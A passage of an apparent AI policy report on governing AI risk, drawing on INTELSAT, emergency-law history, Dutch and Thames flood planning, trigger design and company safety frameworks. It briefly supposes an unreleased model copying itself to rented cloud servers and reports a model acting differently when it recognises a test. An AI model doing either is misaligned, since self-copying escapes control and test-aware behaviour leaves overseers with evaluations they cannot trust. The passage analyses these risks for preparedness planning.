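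The members aimed to have permanent arrangements by the start of 1970, but they did not open the new agreements for signature until 1971, and these took effect in February 1973. The satellites kept working because the interim agreement remained in force until its replacement was ready. The new agreements phased out Comsat's management and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board.

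An interim AI agreement could cover a few inspections and incident reports for three years while diplomats negotiated the rest. INTELSAT's history suggests that the agreement should set a date for renegotiation and stay in force if the talks overrun. But INTELSAT is a weak precedent for the hardest part, which is getting the major powers to join and share control. It offered a service that countries wanted to share and could succeed without the Soviet Union, whereas a limit on dangerous AI would be much less effective without China. The leading country might also be so far ahead after three years that it had no reason to give up its votes.

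### Taxes and benefits that start small

Taxes on wages pay for much of the modern state, so a large fall in paid work would reduce governments' income just as more people needed help. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Anthropic sorted possible responses by how severe the disruption turned out to be. It published them in October 2025 as ideas for discussion rather than as its own policy:

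| Severity of disruption | Examples of responses |
|---|---|
| Almost any scenario | Training grants, tax incentives to keep and retrain workers, faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate disruption | Special help for workers whom AI displaces, taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast and severe disruption | Sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, new taxes on business wealth |

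A government could easily misread this as a timetable, but the measures for severe disruption are also among the slowest to build. The United States has never had a national value-added tax, for example, so it would have to write the rules and register businesses before it could collect any money. If it started only once unemployment was severe, the money would come too late for the people who lost their jobs first.

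Sanders would create a fund of this kind immediately. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If AI becomes enormously profitable, the public would share in the profits even if wages fell. If it doesn't, the government would have taken half of some ordinary companies and frightened investors away from others. A much smaller stake would be easier to justify while nobody knows which will happen.

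The economist Anton Korinek has proposed starting with a small basic income that can grow if AI reduces what people earn from work. A payment of $10 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $32 billion a year. The payment would make little difference to people's lives, but to deliver it the government would have to find every adult, work out how to pay them and stop most of the fraud. After that, it could raise the payment just by changing the amount.

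In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace lost wages, but many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each worker's former pay, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that more than two thirds of eligible workers would receive more in benefits than they had earned at work.

Britain's unemployment insurance is an example of a small scheme that grew. The National Insurance Act of 1911 covered about 2.25 million workers in a few trades, including shipbuilding and construction. In 1920, parliament extended the insurance to around 11 million. The administration survived the expansion, but mass unemployment soon emptied the fund and the government had to lend it money. A basic income would face the same problem, since paying $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. A scheme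 designed to grow therefore needs a source of money that can grow with it.

### Choosing what to prepare

Because governments cannot prepare for everything, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they choose their preparations by what the state would need to be able to do, without first ranking dangers by likelihood. Defence planners have long used this approach. Here a "capability" is something a government can do, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power.

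The planner begins by collecting very different scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they vary three yes-or-no conditions, which gives eight combinations to fill with scenarios. For cyberattacks, the conditions are whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They want variety because a narrow set of scenarios can distort a national plan. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used involved terrorism.

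The next step is to list capabilities as an action and its target, such as "contain" and "deployment". Raters then take each capability and scenario and ask three yes-or-no questions:

- Would the capability meet a need in this crisis?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. If an unreleased model had copied itself to rented cloud computers, raters would ask whether officials could order the cloud companies to shut it down, how much that would help, and how many hospitals or businesses might lose their cloud computers as well.

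Finally, the government chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps substantially without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps substantially and costs the state only money and effort |
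| Load-bearing | helps substantially and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing rule in a crisis that threatens human existence |

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method but rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. In their judgement, a government could improvise only one of the 13. Existing institutions looked better able to cope with biological attacks and cyberattacks than with loss of control or a concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail.

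Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Coordinating institutions is useful in nearly every crisis but can seldom end one alone, so under that rule it counted in just 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI system's deployment.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement between the rankings is expected because the rules overlap. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule, and every worst-case success is also a load-bearing one. With so few ratings, the pilot mostly shows that a small team can use the method.

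It still supports a small first step, naming the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis and finding out whom it would need to call. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that laws on incident reporting assume an official will receive the reports and be able to act on them. Their method does not cover when to build each capability, which triggers should determine, and it measures what a government would need rather than what the government already has.

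### How prepared reform goes wrong

A law drafted in advance can be designed for a different crisis from the one that occurs. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and the plans did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Much of the Coronavirus Act dealt with staff shortages and overloaded services. England's lockdown was imposed under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which parliament had rewritten in 2008 to cover any infection or contamination. Critics argued that the 1984 Act did not permit a national lockdown even after that change, but the Court of Appeal ruled in December 2020 that it did.

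For AI, this favours writing laws around what officials would need to do. A power to disconnect a data centre would be useful whether an emergency was caused by a hacker, a foreign government or a model out of control, while a law about "superintelligence" might not cover any of these cases. But broad powers are easier to misuse, so they need tighter limits on who can use them and for how long.

The expertise needed to carry out a law can disappear while the law stays in place. When Germany suspended military conscription in 2011, it kept the duty in law for a state of tension or defence, but it then closed the district offices that had registered and examined recruits. Parliament could revive conscription with a vote, but the vote would not bring back the offices. Planning staff can also move to more urgent work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this happened during preparations for a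 no-deal Brexit.

The best way to preserve the skills needed in an emergency is to give people regular work that uses them. South Korea's experience is encouraging. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, it created an emergency procedure for approving diagnostic tests. Its first COVID-19 case appeared on 20 January 2020, and regulators approved the first commercial test on 4 February. Besides the legal power to act quickly, the country had working laboratories and companies able to make the tests. Staff at an AI testing body who examine models every month would keep their skills, whereas people who are only on a list of emergency contacts would not.

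Misuse of emergency powers can begin with confusion about the law. In May 2020, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases in which police had charged people under the Coronavirus Act and found every charge wrong. The powers applied only to people who might be infectious, and there was no evidence that these people were. Officers had been given almost no time to learn a complicated new law. Publishing and rehearsing a draft law beforehand would reduce such mistakes. The review was also a useful safeguard because prosecutors could withdraw the charges.

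Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency under a law from 1955. Within weeks it used its new powers to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference. France's highest administrative court declined to release those who appealed. Judges removed other powers, including one to copy data from computers during searches, but only after the police had begun using them.

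The same emergency also lasted much longer than the government had promised. Parliament extended it six times, until November 2017, and then put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Each extension required a vote, but few politicians wanted to vote against it and be blamed for the next attack.

An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, works better in some cases. Most of the remaining temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years, in March 2022, although ministers extended a few by six months. Several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. But Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed others, the last of which lapsed in 2020. The difference probably arose largely because most people could see by 2022 that the pandemic emergency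 was ending, while nobody could declare terrorism over. An AI emergency might also lack a clear end, because a dangerous capability does not go away once developers know how to produce it.

The default when legislators do nothing also matters. In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. If a power instead expires unless the legislature votes to keep it, the government has to win a vote. South Africa's constitution goes further and requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency a second time.

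That stricter rule had no effect during COVID-19. The South African government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month for two years without a parliamentary vote. Britain also used the looser 1984 law instead of its Civil Contingencies Act, whose emergency regulations lapse after 30 days. The same problem arises with AI, because the American government has already used powers against Anthropic that were meant for foreign adversaries. If Congress writes a careful dormant power for AI emergencies, it will also have to tighten the older laws that a president could use instead.

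## Ordering measures so that early steps buy time for later ones

A government cannot build every measure at once, so it has to decide which ones come first and how long the rest can wait. Flood planners have a similar problem. They know the sea is rising but not how fast, and a new storm barrier can take 30 years to plan and build. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two earlier methods into one that orders measures without relying on a single forecast. They count Collingridge among the new method's forerunners because he recommended decisions that people can correct later.

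### How adaptive pathways work

Planners first define success in measurable terms. Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. A plan for the lake succeeds if there are no floods, water runs short no more than about once in ten years, and nature does not suffer.

Planners then work out the condition under which each measure would no longer meet these targets. Haasnoot and colleagues call this condition the *adaptation tipping point*, and they call the time when it is reached the measure's *sell-by date*. For example, a certain lake level is enough until demand in a dry summer exceeds the water the lake can store at that level. That limit is the same in every forecast, but the date when demand reaches it depends on the climate, the population and what farmers grow.

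| Measure for the IJsselmeer | Estimated sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the water level vary more | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the level to +0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Raise it to +0.6 m in spring and adapt the regional water system | 2070–2090 | Some |
| Raise it to +1.1 m in spring and adapt the regional water system | After 2100 | More |

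The next step is to estimate the lead time of the measure's replacement and subtract it from the sell-by date to get the decision point. Suppose a measure will probably last 50 years but could last anywhere from 40 to 60. If its replacement takes 15 years to build, a planner who uses the middle estimate has 35 years to decide, and a cautious planner who uses the lowest has 25.

Planners can then draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show where the government could switch to another measure. The map helps planners rule out bad sequences. Starting with the largest measure makes little sense if it may never be needed and the government could still add it later. Some choices also make others impossible. If the Dutch government relied on large pumps to keep the IJsselmeer low, it could no longer store extra water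 by raising the lake.

Haasnoot and colleagues also mapped the routes preferred by three kinds of people: supporters of strong government control, people who put nature and equality first, and people who trust markets and technology. All three could accept more efficient water use as a first step, so they could leave their disagreements for later.

The last steps are to choose indicators, start the immediate measures, and revise the plan as evidence comes in. A good indicator must be both relevant and measurable. Peak river flows are highly relevant to floods, but they vary so much from year to year that a trend could take decades to show. Sea level, population and land use change more gradually, so planners can detect a trend sooner.

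The dates are only as reliable as the targets and models behind them. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated, mostly from expert judgement and earlier studies, that existing policy for the IJsselmeer would last about 30 years. Newer model results suggested about 50 years for a target of one shortage in ten years. They also warn that politicians sometimes keep targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a measure has failed. Their test was a simplified exercise, so the better evidence comes from two places that have used this kind of planning for years.

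### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency first published in 2012, protects 1.42 million people in and around London. Its thresholds are physical conditions. One is that a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance in any year would reach 6.5 metres above the standard reference level at the Thames Barrier, according to Climate London's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021).

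Another threshold is an average of 50 closures of the Barrier a year. Frequent closures leave engineers less time for maintenance and make the Barrier less reliable. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's report on the first decade of monitoring, noted that the Barrier was only nearing its 200th closure after almost 40 years. The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and public attitudes to flooding. If projections change, it moves the deadlines but keeps the required wall heights.

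Several early steps in the plan buy time for later ones. Higher walls upstream of the Barrier will let the Agency admit higher tides and close the Barrier less often. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, the Agency also intends to stop using the Barrier against smaller river floods from 2035, which will prolong its life until a successor is ready. But this second step increases the flood risk in parts of west London, where the Agency and residents will have to find other protection.

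The first full review led to an updated plan in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Planning time for those downstream defences | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise the defences upstream of the Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
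| Choose what will follow the present Barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The Agency still expects the present Barrier to be adequate until 2070, but it now wants 30 years instead of 20 to plan, approve and build what comes next, so the decision point has moved ten years earlier. Planners of AI measures could easily underestimate lead times too, since few governments have ever set up a testing regime for AI.

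The earlier deadline for the upstream walls has more to do with sea-level rise. For the review, the Environment Agency used the highest rate in the latest British climate projections. Yet its interim review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), had found the sea rising only slightly faster than the plan assumed. An indicator can therefore look reassuring a few years before planners bring a deadline forward by 15 years.

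The original plan favoured either upgrading the Thames Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. The review found four options with very similar costs and benefits, so the Environment Agency is keeping all seven of its options open until it chooses. This is expensive in a crowded estuary because the Agency will need rights to land for every option until then, as its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains.

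The Thames plan is good evidence that regular reviews can correct a timetable, but it is not yet evidence that the Agency will build on time, because the first major deadline is more than a decade away.

### What the Dutch Delta Programme delivered

The Dutch have been trying to carry out a plan of this kind since the early 2010s, and gave it unusually strong institutions. Each year a delta commissioner proposes measures for flood protection, fresh water and land use. Under the Water Act, the minister sends these proposals to parliament (covering letter in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026*, 2025). A Delta Fund pays the national government's share, and the commissioner reviews the whole strategy every six years. The programme's guidance for planners includes the IJsselmeer example.

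Even so, the programme has often been late. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) examined the first phase of the programme's freshwater work, from 2015 to 2021. Nearly three quarters of the measures it examined ran late, and the 15 in the main water system were late by an average of three years. Spending reached €513 million, 40 per cent more than the budget of €365 million. These measures were supposed to be easy, and many were already in other plans. The second phase has also fallen behind.

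The late measures included a new decree on the IJsselmeer's water level, which took five years longer than planned, and a system to continuously measure the flow down a branch of the Rhine, which was four years late. Governments may therefore have to treat monitoring as a measure with its own lead time.

The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Zorgen over zoetwater*, adds that the freshwater programme has no specific, measurable goal, so the auditors could not tell whether it was on schedule to meet its aims by 2050 or whether it had enough money. Haasnoot and colleagues had described this problem with vague targets in 2013. But the auditors also found that measures often stayed on schedule when the minister shared the cost and brought in regional authorities early.

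Estimates for flood protection have also been a problem. In 2014 the Dutch government thought about 1,500 kilometres of dikes and other defences needed strengthening. By 2023 the figure was about 2,000 kilometres, and the government had set aside €12.6 billion for work that would cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). The Court of Audit examined 40 per cent of the dike projects and concluded in *Voorbij de dijk* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2023) that current policy was not fit for the future. The province of Zuid-Holland puts the Delta Fund's shortfall up to 2050 at €12 billion, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*.

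Neglect can also shorten the time a measure stays effective. Two of the Netherlands' six storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements in 2025, partly because maintenance had fallen behind. The government has cancelled many new construction projects to pay for infrastructure repairs, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. An AI testing body could decline in the same way if its budget went to new powers while its equipment and tests became outdated.

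The programme has also had successes. On 1 October 2026 the minister opened new pumps and sluices on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. They let the dam discharge 45 per cent more water and should be enough until around 2045, according to PortNews' *Netherlands completes 32-km Afsluitdijk upgrade, boosts discharge capacity 45%* (2026).

The latest six-yearly review also gave ministers early warning. Commissioner Co Verdaas told them in September 2026 that spending on water had to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP to at least 2 per cent, and that preparations to replace the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam should start immediately (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). The commissioner and the reviews seem to be better at identifying when decisions are needed than the government is at making them on time.

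### Calculating a decision point for AI

Planners can do the same subtraction for AI, though with much weaker data. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Suppose a government believes its present rules will become inadequate when AI can complete tasks that take a person one working month, about 167 hours, with a 50% success rate. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach that level (log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4).

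Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months, while METR's older estimate was every seven months. A roughly tenfold increase would take about 13.5 months at the first rate and about 23.7 months at the second.

| Doubling time | AI reaches month-long tasks | Decision point, 18-month lead time | Decision point, 6-month lead time |
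|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2027 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | October 2026 | October 2027 |

In both cases, it is already too late to start a measure that takes 18 months. If the government can cut the lead time to six months, it could still finish in time, but at the faster rate it would have to decide by December 2026. At the 89-day doubling time that METR reported in January, AI would reach month-long tasks in March 2027, and even the six-month measure should have started in September 2026.

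The two rates in the table give dates for the threshold that are about ten months apart. Cutting the lead time from 18 months to six saves twelve months at either rate. A government may therefore gain more by preparing the measure than by working out which forecast is right.

The starting figure is very uncertain because it is at the limit of what METR can measure, and the true value could be higher. If it was 32 hours, every date in the table would come one doubling earlier, which is four or seven months depending on the doubling rate. But if the government cares about ordinary work inside AI companies, where Redwood Research found horizons a half or a third as long, the dates would come one to 1.6 doublings later. With seven-month doublings, the decision point for the 18-month measure would fall between May and October 2027, and the government could still meet it.

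Task length also does not show how AI will affect society. The calculation is most reasonable for a measure such as oversight of automated AI research, where the danger is closely tied to AI's ability to do long technical tasks. It is a much weaker guide to when unemployment insurance will fail.

### A route from reporting to licensing

A government could require reporting first, then audits as well, and eventually licenses for the most advanced systems. The conditions below are one way to describe when each step would no longer be enough.

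| Step | What the government gains | When it stops being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The company's account of its tests and incidents | Officials can no longer rely on that account, for example because an outside test contradicts it |
| Audits | An independent check | A model could do irreversible harm before an auditor's warning has any effect |
| Licensing | The power to refuse a release | The danger arises during development, or from systems built abroad |

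The last condition may be met early. OpenAI had not released the models that attacked outside companies in July 2026, so a licence that applied only to releases would not have covered them. A licensing law might therefore have to cover internal use from the start, and diplomats would need to begin work on foreign systems well before the licence takes effect.

These steps buy time differently from those on the Thames. Higher river walls postpone the day when London needs a new barrier, whereas reporting gives officials earlier warning and leaves less work for later, without slowing AI down. Auditors learn from the reports what to look for, and audits give people experience they could later use to judge licence applications. Defences for the power grid are more like river walls, since they raise the level of AI hacking that the country can withstand without requiring licences.

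If each step waits for the previous one, the lead times add up. Suppose audits take six months to set up and must run for a year before anyone can write good licensing tests, and the licensing law then takes another year, for a total of 30 months. If the country needs the licence by April 2028, the slower date in the calculation above, the government should have started in October 2025. If legislators instead draft and pass the law during the first year of audits, the total falls to 18 months and the government should have started in October 2026. That date has passed too, but the licence would be only slightly late instead of more than a year late.

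Existing AI rules seldom state an end condition of this kind. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent frameworks and found that all four allow for revision but do not specify what information should prompt it. For instance, it is unclear what the European Union would have to learn before it added a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because very detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. But without even a rough end condition, nobody can calculate when work on the next step has to begin.

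Governments can also plan too few years ahead. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a measure against such a risk takes four years to build, the decision to start building would be due before the risk entered the assessment.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a more flexible sequence for public bodies that use AI. New AI abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger independent review, stricter human oversight or suspension, and officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework, but its short review cycle suits AI much better than the five- or ten-year cycles used in flood planning.

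### Where the flood comparison fails

At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, a rate that adds less than two centimetres between the Environment Agency's five-yearly reviews. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 380-fold in five years if it doubled every seven months, and about 33,000-fold if it doubled every four. Haasnoot and colleagues can accept an approximate date because a ten-year error in a 50-year estimate still leaves time to react, but at either AI growth rate, a ten-month error can determine whether a measure is ready in time.

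AI abilities can also appear suddenly. Kolt and colleagues compare this to water freezing at a certain temperature. Average performance in training may improve smoothly while a particular ability, such as finding a new kind of software flaw, is absent in one model and present in the next. A planner who waits for the indicator to get close to the threshold might therefore get no warning. For sudden and dangerous abilities, it is safer to set the decision point well before the calculated date, or to choose measures that work without warning.

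Flood planners argue about projections, but they can mostly agree on what they are measuring because anyone can read a tide gauge. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies, by contrast, publish substantially different thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. If governments and companies disagree about whether AI has reached a threshold, they may fail to act together.

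AI companies can react to a plan for regulating them, whereas the sea does not react to a flood plan. A company that knows a certain test score will lead to compulsory audits could postpone the test, keep its best model for internal use, or train a model to do well on other tasks first. It could also rush out a model before a licensing law takes effect. Even honest companies might do some of these things to keep up with competitors. If a regulator relies on the companies' own figures, its indicators may therefore be least reliable just before a decision point.

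But companies, unlike the sea, can also slow down. If an AI measure is running six months late, a government can ask a handful of companies to delay their most dangerous work for six months. The Environment Agency will not have that option if the new defences are not ready by 2070.

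## Writing triggers that lead to action

Calculating a decision point does not ensure that anyone acts on it, so a government with a licensing law in reserve still needs a rule for bringing that law into force. Companies or ministers who dislike the result will look for gaps in the rule.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose Congress has passed a dormant licensing law for AI systems that could help an amateur attack a power grid. A complete trigger for that law might read:

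> Every three months, CAISI will test the most capable AI systems, including unreleased ones, with their safeguards switched off. It will give each system to 20 volunteers with no training in hacking and ask them to shut down a replica of an electricity substation within a week. If at least four succeed, the Secretary of Commerce must bring the licensing law into force within 14 days. The President may postpone this once, by 30 days, and must publish the reasons. Only Congress may cancel it.

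| Part | In the example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Volunteers who shut down the replica with AI help | Each side defines "dangerous hacking ability" to suit itself |
| Measurer | CAISI | Companies judge their own systems, or nobody tests them |
| Level | Four of 20 | Officials watch the number rise and argue about whether it is high enough |
| Action | The licensing law comes into force | The government expresses concern |
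| Responsible actor | The Secretary of Commerce | Each department waits for another |
| Deadline | 14 days | The Secretary studies the result until after the next election |
| Override | One postponement by the President, cancellation by Congress | Nobody can stop a false alarm, or anyone with influence can stop a real one |

The trigger level is hard to set because chance affects the test results. Suppose a system enables one amateur in five to succeed. In about 41 per cent of tests, fewer than four of the 20 volunteers will succeed, so a trigger set at four will miss the system. If CAISI lowers the level to two, the trigger will miss the system in only 7 per cent of tests. But it will then raise a false alarm in about 26 per cent of tests of a much safer system, one that enables only one amateur in 20 to succeed. More volunteers would reduce both errors but would make the test slower and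 more expensive.

Whoever measures the capability also needs access to the models. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so this trigger would need a law requiring companies to submit their systems for testing. Even then, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra.

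### If-then commitments

Many AI companies have already written triggers for themselves, called *if-then commitments*. A company promises to have specified safeguards ready by the time a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays releasing the model or stops developing it. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

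Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model could release it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that could not do both should not even keep the model.

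A commitment to adopt safeguards once AI reaches a specified capability is attractive when nobody knows when that will happen, because people can agree to it without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect the capability soon would expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing.

It is hard to test whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal test would ask ordinary people to build a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which is out of the question. Researchers can run safer laboratory versions, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky recommends a safety buffer, so that the safeguards become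 compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near.

He also expected regulators to enforce such commitments eventually. At the time, nearly all of them were voluntary.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

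The promise had some effect. To meet its standard, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, before reaching the higher levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its uncertainty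 about the risk weakened its case. It also doubted that one company could achieve the security needed at higher levels.

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions, arguing that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. A board member said the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

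Anthropic's new policy keeps a narrower commitment for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and lacks a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, so the new indicator may be even harder to measure than the one it replaced, which Anthropic had also found hard to measure.

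Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and another company official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board may approve after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was the ninth version in less than three years. Some revisions were sensible corrections, but they show how easily a company can move a threshold it set itself. For example, when Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late under the first version, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be true.

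Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the February change. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this did not require ironclad commitments as long as falling short would be embarrassing. But a company can avoid much of that embarrassment by changing the standard before falling short of it. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned several earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

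Anthropic now also sets itself nonbinding public goals. One was to build, by January 2027, a method that found weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A dated goal can evidently produce useful work, although Anthropic both set this one and judged the result.

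On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its capability threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, but a trigger should specify whether it applies to one model or to the whole company. In the February policy, the duty to seek an outside review depends on whether a risk report covers a model that meets the threshold.

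On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay after all. It moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

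Anthropic paused nine months after it stopped promising to do so, which shows that a pause doesn't require a written commitment. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required this delay or can make it last until the safeguards are ready. Amodei appears to accept that this is a weakness. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation that, as Mathur describes them, would let regulators block both the training and the release of a model whose risks were unacceptable.

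### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities, with "Critical" as the highest level. The early version Karnofsky described would have required stopping development of a model that was still rated Critical after OpenAI applied its safeguards.

OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, as GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). New monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named the model OpenAI's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

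OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and released the model. It limited the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This denied some customers a product they wanted, but OpenAI had settled the details only after it knew what the model could do and what the company would lose by restricting it.

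In November, OpenAI released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. In a company test on recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI again tightened its restrictions and admitted that they would hinder some legitimate security research. Yet both Astras are rated Critical, the highest level, so no further growth in hacking ability can trigger a new response. A scale for a fast-moving technology needs levels above those that current models have reached.

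OpenAI has also paused work without waiting for a new capability level. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

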